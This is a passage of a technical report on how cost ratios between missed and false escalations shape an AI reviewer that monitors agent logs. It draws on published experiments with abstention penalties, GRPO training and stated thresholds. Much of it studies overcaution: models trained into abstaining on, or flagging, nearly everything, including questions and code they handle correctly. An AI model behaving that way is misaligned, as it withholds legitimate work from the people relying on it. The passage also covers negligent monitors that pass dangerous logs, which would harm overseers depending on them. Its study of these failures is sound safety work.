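*Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (Moothedath, Agarwal and colleagues) extends the rule to unequal costs. A small model on a device can send difficult cases to a larger model on a server. If a false positive costs F, a missed case costs M and sending a case costs b, the device should send every case whose probability of being positive is between b/M and 1 − b/F. This is the same calculation as above, and it becomes Chow's rule when the two error costs are equal.

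Two thresholds are necessary because a single cut-off on confidence treats doubt about a benign verdict the same as doubt about a dangerous one. A reviewer told to ask whenever it was less than 90% sure would not ask about a log with a 5% chance of danger, since it would be 95% sure the log was benign. Its average penalty would be 0.95 instead of 0.3.

Small models are often poorly calibrated, so Moothedath and colleagues also built a version that learns the two thresholds as it works. It sends a random share of apparently clear cases to the server, because confident mistakes would otherwise go undetected. In one test, a classifier trained on chest scans was applied to images of breast tissue and, on its own, gave false negatives on 38% of the images and false positives on 17%. With learned thresholds, false negatives fell below 1% and false positives rose to 28%. The method helped little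 in a test on phishing websites, where never using the server gave a lower total penalty once the penalty for sending a case exceeded 0.3. The researchers also treat the larger model's answer as the truth, which a company could not safely do with an agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

If the check can be wrong, the range in which it is worthwhile shrinks. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the medical version, in which Pauker and Kassirer replaced a single treatment threshold with two. Below the lower one, a doctor should rule out the disease without a test, and above the upper one, a doctor should treat without a test. Suppose the reviewer's check costs 0.3 but gives the wrong answer for 10% of dangerous logs and 10% of benign ones. Asking and then following the answer has an expected cost of

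0.3 + 0.1 × 19p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 1.8p.

Asking is now best only when the chance of danger is between about 2.3% and 21%. At 50%, the reviewer should escalate at once, because even a reassuring answer would leave a 10% chance of danger.

The same reasoning works with graded responses. Moothedath and colleagues show that a system should ask when the lowest expected penalty among its possible answers exceeds the penalty for asking. That lowest expected penalty was 0.197 for the log in the FIRM example. Both penalties must be on the same scale. A penalty of 0.3 for a check, on a scale where a false escalation has a penalty of 1, becomes 0.015 on the FIRM table's scale. This is less than 0.197, so the reviewer should ask.

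Waiting is another way to get more information. Taggart and colleagues considered a service that can warn of heavy rain two days ahead or wait until the day before, when its threshold for warning is a 25% probability. They set the penalty for retracting an early warning at 15 times the penalty for warning only the day before. The best threshold for the early warning was 35% for the automated forecasts and 40% for the official ones. A reviewer that reads a log while the agent is still working could likewise use a higher threshold for its first alert than for later ones, provided the harm can't happen before the reviewer next checks the log.

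### What graded cases require of the labels

To score graded responses, the writers of planted logs have to say how bad each outcome would be, not only whether the log is dangerous or benign, and they need a standard that somebody else could check. "More than $10,000 of damage" is a usable boundary for an alert, but "serious" is too vague. Taggart and Wilke note that vague categories let two forecasters with identical probabilities issue different warnings. Britain's Met Office bases its warnings on likely impact, which it describes in words, and does not verify them objectively.

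The label should also describe the outcome rather than the response its writer would recommend. If a writer labels a harmless log "note" because it looks suspicious, the label already includes a judgement about probability and cost, and the FIRM score then applies the cost ratio a second time. The log's true level is "harmless", even if a careful reviewer would be right to note it. To keep a log's appearance from revealing its level, writers can extend the paired design of the baggage test to harmless, minor and severe versions of each log.

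In medicine, outcomes are harder to fix in advance, so researchers usually label each case with the recommended response. Three physicians independently labelled the cases for Ramaswamy and colleagues using published guidelines, and they agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). For half of the cases, they accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. Only 0.6% of the chatbot's answers to those cases were less urgent than both accepted levels. But when "within 48 hours" and "emergency department" were both acceptable, the chatbot chose the less urgent one 73% of the time, and counting either answer as correct hides that preference.

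Developers can average the penalties over the labels so that the score still reflects the ratio between the penalties for missed and false escalations. If labellers are evenly split between a note and an alert, the average FIRM penalty is 1.9 for a note and 0.1 for an alert.

Other experts may disagree even when one team agrees. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six other models. A physician on their team labelled a sample of the answers without seeing the levels that two AI judges had assigned. On 15 answers that had already caused disagreement, the physician chose a level within the accepted range only six times.

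They also found that the form of the answer can change the result. Given one asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 chose the right level in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to reply with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. On the four emergencies among the original cases, however, models fell short more often in free text (50% of answers) than with the original instructions (17%). Every apparent miss in free text was advice to seek care the same day. In 60% of the free-text answers, the models made going to hospital depend on something that the patient should check or report. The original test forbade clarifying questions, so it could not measure whether asking would have led to the right decision.

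Developers who want to score asking as a response therefore have to write answers to likely questions as well as the log. They also have to penalize each question, or the reviewer will ask about everything, just as it would note everything if notes were always acceptable. They need enough cases at the highest level, where errors carry the most weight. With 80 emergencies, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and 16 versions of the same emergency provide much less evidence than 16 different ones.

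## How error penalties produce overcaution or negligence in training

Penalties of 1 and 19 imply a threshold of 5%, but a model trained with them may not learn to apply that threshold. Reinforcement learning changes a model gradually, so a reviewer can come to escalate everything, or nothing, before it learns to tell dangerous logs from benign ones.

The closest experiments come from question answering. Researchers give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (saying "I don't know") and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering has an expected reward of q − (1 − q)λ, which is positive when

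q > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 19, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% sure.

Answering corresponds to passing a log, and abstaining to escalating it. For a model that knows how likely it is to be right, the incentives are the same as in the running example. If the developers add one point for every benign log, whatever the reviewer does, then passing a benign log earns 1, passing a dangerous one loses 19, and escalating either earns 0. The added points don't depend on the decision, so, as shown earlier, they don't change the threshold.

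The analogy has limits, however. A false escalation would get a negative score, but abstaining never does, so a model that abstains needlessly only misses points it could have earned. Abstaining is also never the right answer, because every question has a correct answer, whereas escalating is the right response to a dangerous log. And a model can raise its chance of answering correctly by reasoning better, but a reviewer can't change a log's label.

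### Penalties in the prompt and penalties in training

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether models respond to a penalty they only read about. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that "I don't know" would lose none. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

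Abstention was almost as rare on grade-school mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, some models abstained more when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100. In one mathematics problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

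Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The table shows the results on 2,538 validation problems.

| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
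| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Raising the training penalty λ from 5 to 10 avoided 2.5 wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 19 correct ones, or 7.6 for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile at a penalty of 10 but not at 5, so each model beats the other at the penalty it was trained for. At a penalty of 2 or 5, however, the model trained at λ = 1 narrowly beats the model trained for that penalty, so the models trained at λ = 2 and λ = 5 are slightly overcautious. At a penalty of 19, only the model trained at λ = 10 would beat one that never answers.

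Training one model to follow the penalty stated in its prompt worked less well. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the five penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models.

On logic puzzles, the highest penalty produced complete overcaution. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned at λ = 10 to abstain on most hard puzzles and answer most easy ones, but at λ = 20 it learned to abstain on everything. A better policy was within reach. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored errors at 20 points, the model trained at λ = 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers gets 0. (The paper gives conflicting error rates for these puzzles. The main text puts them below 2% for every λ of 1 or more, but an appendix caption gives 10% to 15% for penalties of 10 and above.)

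### Why the change is abrupt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, looked for the penalty at which a model switches from answering to abstaining. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another small open model, which got 70.1% of its answers right on grade-school mathematics. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining give the same average reward when the penalty λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties above and below this value.

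| Penalty λ | Multiple of the critical value | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Held-out problems on which the model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | ¼ | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, though it should have kept answering those. At the lower penalties, it made the opposite mistake and still answered most of the problems on which its original success rate was too low to justify answering.

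The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same problem, eight in this experiment. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely.

At λ = 9.38, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −2.1, while abstaining gets 0. In any group on such a problem that contains both choices, abstaining therefore scores higher on average. The same holds for later groups, so training keeps pushing the model towards always abstaining on such problems unless its accuracy improves.

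Accuracy improves with practice, so Bottman and Oblomkov describe training as a race to become accurate enough before the model stops answering. At λ = 2.93, answering scores better on average than abstaining once the model is right 75% of the time, and the model passed that level within 40 steps. At λ = 9.38, it needed to be right 90% of the time, but the two runs reached only 80% and 77%. Answers had almost disappeared from the training samples by step 50 in one run and step 80 in the other. A model that no longer answers gets no more practice, and groups in which every attempt abstains give no training signal.

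The race doesn't explain why the model gave up on problems it always solved. Bottman and Oblomkov point instead to how training on one problem affects others. In their models for code review and logic, an update that made one verdict more likely on some items made it more likely on others too, almost as if the model had a single setting for all of them. They didn't measure whether this also happens with abstention.

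A control experiment on logic problems tested the race between improvement and collapse. It replaced the real reward with a random one that had the same average, so improving did not raise the model's reward. In nine pairs of runs that started just on the losing side of the race, five runs with the real reward recovered, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine runs with the random reward collapsed. The control did not cover the abstention task.

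### Code review, where both errors count

Another of their experiments is closer to escalation because the model can make both kinds of error. It reads a Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it should fail. The model always gets 0.3 for a "correct" verdict, even on a buggy function, because in practice tests can't prove that code is correct. For a "buggy" verdict, it gets a larger or smaller reward r if the function does fail on that input, and nothing otherwise.

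Bottman and Oblomkov describe each reward by the payoff ratio, which is r times the model's initial rate of working examples, divided by 0.3. When the ratio is above 1, looking for a bug in a buggy function initially yields more reward than calling the function correct. The table shows results for a coding model with 3 billion parameters.

| Payoff ratio | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
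|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |
| 1.25, trained on buggy functions only | 100% | 0% |

At 0.95 the model became negligent and passed everything. At 3 it became overcautious and flagged more than half of the correct functions, even though flagging a correct function never earned anything. Training it to answer "buggy" on the faulty functions also made it more likely to give that answer on correct ones. Without any benign cases (last row), the model flagged every correct function in the test within 30 steps, so planted sets need both kinds of case for training as well as for measurement. Each row is a single run.

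How a model is trained before it faces harsh penalties also matters. On harder logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model from the start at a harsh payoff ratio of 0.92. In three runs, its share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% by step 40 and ended no higher than 47%. When they first rewarded the model only for verified verdicts, then switched to the same ratio, the share never fell below 67%. Developers might likewise begin with a moderate cost ratio and raise it once the reviewer can tell planted logs apart, although these experiments didn't test that.

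### How abstention can stop a model from learning

A model that abstains too much still loses points it could earn on easy questions, so one might expect training to bring it back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why this can fail. Let P be the probability that the model answers a question and v the log-odds of answering. If each question had its own v, the push on it would be

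P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the expected reward for answering. The second term comes from the anchor, a penalty that developers commonly add to keep a model close to its original behaviour. The number β sets its strength, and v₀ is the original value of v.

The collapse then happens in four steps:

1. The original model answers nearly everything, and on average this loses points. In one of their simulations λ is 4.5, half of the questions have a 90% chance of a correct answer and half have a 20% chance. Answering has an expected reward of 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one.
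2. The model decides whether to answer from a limited internal signal that all questions share. The hard questions push harder, so they lower the answer probability on easy questions too.
3. As P falls, the factor P(1 − P) shrinks from 0.25 at P = 50% to about 0.01 at 1% and 0.0001 at 0.01%. Easy questions still favour answering, but their push becomes negligible.
4. The same factor multiplies the anchor, so it weakens at exactly the point where it should pull the model back.

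The anchor is also too weak to prevent the collapse. In the simulation, the model starts by answering about 88% of questions. Moving from there to complete abstention adds about 2.1 to the anchor's distance measure. With β = 0.01, the penalty for that move is 0.02 points per question, while abstaining gains about 1.3.

Che and colleagues tested this on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They followed 500 questions that the model could answer, and its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 100%, which showed that the reward signal from the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

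A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed within ten steps. It refused to answer for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again, but Che and colleagues ran this experiment only once. They chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they made the model's first word determine whether it answered or refused. The results may differ for refusals in free text.

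The planted set in the running example meets the condition in the first step, because passing every log would be right 80% of the time, below the 95% that a ratio of 19 requires. Training would therefore push a reviewer that starts by passing nearly everything towards escalating everything. With the penalties corrected for real use (0.095 for a miss and 1.25 for a false escalation), the push towards passing would be about 53 times as strong as the push towards escalating for a reviewer that can't yet distinguish the logs. Both predictions extrapolate from the theory, since none of these experiments used planted logs.

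### The proposed repair

Che and colleagues recommend removing the choice to abstain from training:

1. During training, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c.
2. The reward is α × correct + 1 − (c − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0 and α is greater than 1. They used α = 2.
3. In use, ordinary software compares c with λ/(1 + λ) and withholds the answer if c is too low.

The gradient on the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the true probability. It has no factor P(1 − P) and is largest when c is furthest from q, so learning can't stall at a bad report.

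A large enough weight α prevents a different failure, in which a model increases its reward by getting worse at hard questions and reporting lower confidence. If a model accurately reports its chance q of being right, its expected reward is αq + 1 − q(1 − q), which changes at a rate of α − 1 + 2q as q rises. With α = 0, the rate is negative whenever q is below 50%, so lowering q raises the expected reward. With α above 1, the rate is always positive. RLCR, the confidence reward described earlier, sets α to exactly 1, so the incentive to improve disappears only at q = 0.

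On the same mix of questions, the smaller model trained this way raised the share it would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The larger model's share reached 98% and its accuracy 94%. For both models, Che and colleagues used a simple classifier to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

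For planted logs, the repair amounts to training the stated probability of danger directly, as described earlier, with no correctness term.

### When standardising removes the cost ratio

After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. For a reviewer that only escalates or passes, this division completely removes the effect of the ratio between the penalties for missed and false escalations.

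The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose the reviewer makes eight attempts at one dangerous planted log and escalates it in six. The table shows the value that training assigns to each attempt.

| | Escalation, miss penalty 19 | Pass, miss penalty 19 | Escalation, miss penalty 1 | Pass, miss penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −19 | 0 | −1 |
| After subtracting the average | +4.75 | −14.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
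| After dividing by the standard deviation | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Multiplying the penalty by 19 multiplies both the differences from the average and the standard deviation by 19, so the factor cancels for any split between escalations and passes. The penalty for a false escalation cancels in the same way on benign logs.

If the reviewer can't tell a dangerous log from a benign one, the two then change its tendency to escalate by equal and opposite amounts on average. Training therefore favours escalation only when more than half of the logs that look like this are dangerous. The developers intended a threshold of 5% but get 50%, the same as if they had scored plain accuracy. With the skill assumed throughout, a reviewer at the 50% threshold would miss 46 of the 200 dangerous planted logs and escalate 27 benign ones. Under the intended penalties, its total would be about 900, compared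 with 312 at the 5% threshold and 800 for escalating everything.

Published work supports the derivation. Bottman and Oblomkov note that when a group contains only two reward values, standardised rewards depend only on how many attempts received each value. They report that He and colleagues (2026) don't divide by the standard deviation for this reason when their abstention rewards encode a target confidence.

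Che and colleagues derive a related effect in question answering. When seven of eight attempts in a group abstain and one answers, standardising gives that answer a value of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever λ is. The effective penalty is then 1 and the threshold is 50%. If λ = 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, but training would encourage answers to questions on which the model is only 50% to 82% sure. λ still has some influence in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because these groups have three reward values. Attempts at a log with two possible verdicts never have three reward values unless the developers add graded responses or a separate penalty for badly formatted replies.

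Variants of the algorithm differ on this point. The last column applies the derivation to a reviewer with two verdicts.

| Method | How it scales rewards | Does a miss penalty of 19 differ from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by each group's standard deviation | No |
| DAPO | Does the same, but replaces groups in which all rewards are equal | No |
| RLOO, Dr. GRPO | Compare with an average but do not divide | Yes |
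| REINFORCE++ | Normalises over the whole batch | Yes |

Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, and Bottman and Oblomkov also left out the division, so λ had its full effect in their experiments.

According to Che and colleagues, TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues (2026), reduces wrong answers without runaway abstention. But it would not have revealed the problem, because it uses λ = 1, so an effective penalty of 1 changes nothing. Scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers −1 also makes it less likely that answering everything loses points.

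TIAR (trajectory-informed advantage reweighting), by Pan and colleagues (2026), adjusts its reward for abstaining according to how often the model's sampled answers are right. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that Pan and colleagues add this reward after standardising, because otherwise it would change the group's average and standard deviation. Developers with planted logs could likewise standardise first, then multiply the values on dangerous logs by 19. Copying the adaptive part is riskier, because an escalation bonus that changes with the reviewer's accuracy would also change the cost ratio during training.

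Developers can also restore the ratio by changing the mix of cases. If they standardise rewards but show each dangerous log 19 times as often, the threshold on the original planted set is 5% again. Training then uses 3,800 dangerous examples for every 800 benign ones. To suit real use, where 1 log in 1,000 is dangerous, the mix should contain 19 dangerous logs for every 999 benign ones. A reviewer that passes everything would be right on 98% of that mix, so negligence becomes the more likely failure.

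### Signs to watch for during training

Average reward is a poor warning sign because it can rise during a collapse. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, it rose towards zero as the model stopped answering. In the running example, a reviewer that switches from passing every planted log to escalating every one improves its average reward from −3.8 to −0.8 per log without getting better at telling dangerous logs from benign ones. Developers should therefore plot escalation rates for dangerous and benign logs separately. The table gives the values to expect on the planted set with penalties of 1 and 19.

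| | Escalates everything | Standardising has removed the ratio | Passes everything | Right cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous logs escalated | 100% | 77% | 0% | 97% |
| Benign logs escalated | 100% | 3% | 0% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 93% | 80% | 79% |
| Average reward per log | −0.8 | −0.9 | −3.8 | −0.3 |

The second column is the easiest to overlook because it has the highest accuracy. Developers can confirm the cause with a short experiment that trains one copy with a miss penalty of 19 and another with a penalty of 1. If the two copies behave alike, the penalty ratio isn't affecting the model.

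Developers should also record how many groups have the same decision in every attempt. A reviewer that escalates a certain kind of dangerous log 3% of the time will pass it in all eight attempts in 78% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. The reviewer is becoming negligent if a rising share of groups pass a dangerous log in every attempt, and overcautious if a rising share escalate a benign log in every attempt.

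A model that has collapsed to a single verdict may still distinguish true cases from false ones internally. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a logic model's internal activity before training. After the model collapsed, the same classifier still ranked true and false cases correctly 92% to 99% of the time. Developers can run a similar check by asking a collapsed reviewer for the probability that each planted log is dangerous. If dangerous logs still get higher probabilities than benign ones, the reward is at fault and the reviewer may need only a different threshold.

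Models sometimes recover from an early swing during training. On the logic puzzles, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained at λ = 10 abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic models fell to 6% honest verdicts, then recovered to 68%. A model may recover while the rarer decision still appears in the training samples and is more often right than before. More training with the same reward is unlikely to help within a reasonable time once that decision has disappeared.

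## Costs in the reward, in the instructions or in a later threshold

Developers can put the cost ratio in the training reward, where the collapses described above began, or state it in the instructions that a model reads with each case. They can also keep it out of the model and have ordinary software compare the model's stated probability with a threshold set by the ratio. With a ratio of 19, all three methods should lead to escalation above a 5% chance of danger, but in experiments they often lead to different decisions.

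### In the training loss or afterwards

Autor and colleagues found what they call the aligned learning premise to be false in both of the applications they tested. The premise is that a model should be trained on the costs its owner cares about, so that it learns what matters most to the owner.

They argue that a training loss determines both which report is best given the information the model already has, which they call choosing, and how much the model gains by acquiring more, which they call learning. Weighting the loss by the costs gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive for learning.

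Suppose a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the developers multiply the logarithmic penalty on every patient with pneumonia by 99. As shown earlier, this weight inflates the best report, to 97.7% for a patient with a 30% chance of pneumonia and 99.6% for a patient with a 70% chance. A model that learns to tell these two patients apart hardly changes its reports, so its loss hardly falls.

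The table shows how much the average loss falls when a model learns to split a group of patients into two halves with different risks. The two weights always add up to 2, so a heavier weight on one class doesn't increase the overall loss.

| What the model learns | No weighting | 19 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To split a 50% group into 30% and 70% | 0.082 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| To split a 5% group into 1% and 9% | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.008 |
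| To split a 1% group into 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0061 | 0.0041 |

With a weight of 99, the split in the first row reduces the loss only about 1/25 as much as it does without weighting. Raising both weights together wouldn't help, because developers would normally compensate with smaller training steps.

However, each weight preserves the incentive near its own threshold, which is 5% for a ratio of 19 and 1% for a ratio of 99. Those are the cases where a better estimate can change a decision, so the theory alone doesn't prove that weighting does harm. Autor and colleagues accept that weighting might help where the early stages of learning are very easy.

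The researchers tested the premise with deep neural networks on chest X-rays and with vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images. In each test they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one group of models with these weights. They trained the other group without them, then adjusted its predictions for the same weights. They ran each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which only the first group had been trained to minimise.

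| Class with the extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Score for final classifications, in training | Score for final classifications, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
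| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

For pneumonia, applying the weights after training reduced the loss by 7%, and even the worst of those five runs had a lower loss (0.755) than the best run with weighted training (0.796). The final classifications improved less, and for two of the chest conditions they didn't improve at all, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses a threshold. The researchers used the test images to choose the best point of each run, which inflates the results of both methods.

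They also tried training without weights and leaving the predictions unadjusted. This scored significantly worse on the weighted measures than weighted training did. So if nobody can apply the costs later, training on them is better than ignoring them.

### Why the stage may matter less for two classes

Earlier researchers thought the choice of stage made little difference. Elkan considered two kinds of model that were common in 2001. A Bayesian classifier learns separately what each class looks like, so adding copies of the dangerous cases changes only its estimate of the base rate. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of questions, and the usual methods for building one pick nearly the same questions whatever the mix of cases. But if dangerous cases are rare, standard pruning, which simplifies the finished tree, often reduces it to a single answer, "benign". Elkan recommended training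 on the unaltered data and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, tested both stages on nine public datasets about fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit. Costs varied by case. For example, a missed fraud cost the transaction amount, while an investigation cost a fixed sum. The table shows average savings, where 0 matches the better constant policy and 1 is perfect.

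| Model and training loss | Threshold of 50% | Threshold set by the costs | Threshold set by the costs, after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, plain | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, weighted by cost | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Neural network, plain | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Neural network, weighted by cost | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Boosted trees, plain | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
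| Boosted trees, weighted by cost | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

On real data, the neural network's savings were 0.12 when costs were not used, 0.40 or 0.41 when they were used once, and 0.13 when they were used twice. Savings fell in the last case because a cost-based threshold was applied to reports that already included the costs. Recalibration recovered most of the lost savings. Vanderschueren and colleagues also trained models directly on expected cost. With a suitable threshold, both ways of including costs in the training loss improved savings only for logistic regression, the simplest of the three models.

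For the neural network, weighting during training and applying the costs afterwards performed nearly equally well. Autor and colleagues' experiments don't contradict this, because their models chose among several classes. The researchers describe earlier two-class results as broadly consistent with their own, and suggest that weighting does more harm as the prediction problem gets more complex. A reviewer that sorts logs into dangerous and benign has only two classes, so weighted training might do it little harm.

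None of these models was a language model or an agent. They learned from labelled images or tables of data, and the developers could read a probability from each one.

### In the instructions

A language model's instructions can include a cost ratio, so changing the ratio would only require editing a sentence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models from four families use such a sentence. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The researchers analysed a fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, separately. After each prediction, the model chose between acting on it and escalating to a human.

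In most trials the prompt included a hint with an accuracy figure, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This let the researchers estimate what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. At first they stated no costs. The last column of the table gives the ratio of error cost to escalation cost that would justify each threshold.

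| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right. Nobody had told the models the costs of errors, so the other thresholds aren't wrong in themselves, but they are hard to foresee because neither model size nor family predicted them. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would cut its implied cost ratio from 11 to about 2 without anyone deciding to.

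The researchers then told two of the models that acting on a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate when their accuracy was below 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice this rule requires.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No stated costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
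| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change helped Qwen3.5-9B much by itself. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. With both changes, Qwen3.5-9B still chose wrongly about one time in five, and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight. The hint gave both models the accuracy, so they only had to multiply the error rate by four and check whether the result exceeded 1.

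Smaller models that answer without reasoning can do far worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt gave a candidate answer, its probability of being correct and the threshold, and the model had to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. A gradual switch between abstaining and answering also lowers this score, but a model that switched fairly gradually around the right thresholds would still get about 0.22.

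In ordinary question answering, the wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. A reader who saw only the 91% might conclude that the models were accounting for the cost of errors.

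Moon therefore recommends checking whether decisions respond to the stated threshold. One check doesn't require knowing what the model believes. If a model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline it at every higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this rule on up to 40% of the questions. Developers could run the same check on a reviewer by giving it each planted log with stated cost ratios of 4, 19 and 99. If the reviewer escalates a log at 4 but passes it at 19, it isn't applying the ratio consistently.

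Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but still not fully. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, abstains below about 39% confidence when its instructions don't mention a threshold. When given a threshold, the model puts too little weight on its own confidence. The paper estimates that a one-point rise in confidence offsets only 0.66 points of the stated threshold. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

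*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests whether models adapt when the stated penalty for an error changes. According to Moon, their abstention rate hardly changed, but applying a threshold afterwards to their stated confidence improved their scores. The stated confidence evidently contained some useful information about the models' errors that they didn't use when choosing whether to answer.

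### Training a model to follow a stated ratio

Since instructions alone work poorly, developers might train a single model to follow whatever cost ratio its prompt contains. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on written solutions. Each solution takes the accuracy from the hint, subtracts it from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies that by the cost ratio and compares the result with 1. With an accuracy of 91% and a ratio of 20, the expected cost of acting is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, which is above 1, so the model should escalate.

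The training covered the hotel, loan and Wikipedia tasks and six ratios from 2 to 50. The researchers then tested the model on those tasks and on the film task, which it had not trained on, with three ways of wording the costs. It made the right choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and wording, including all three for films, and 98.3% of the time in the other.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the prompt supplied the probability, so the model only had to find two numbers in a text and do one line of arithmetic. The test also used the same six ratios as training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle a ratio of 19, although the arithmetic would be no harder.

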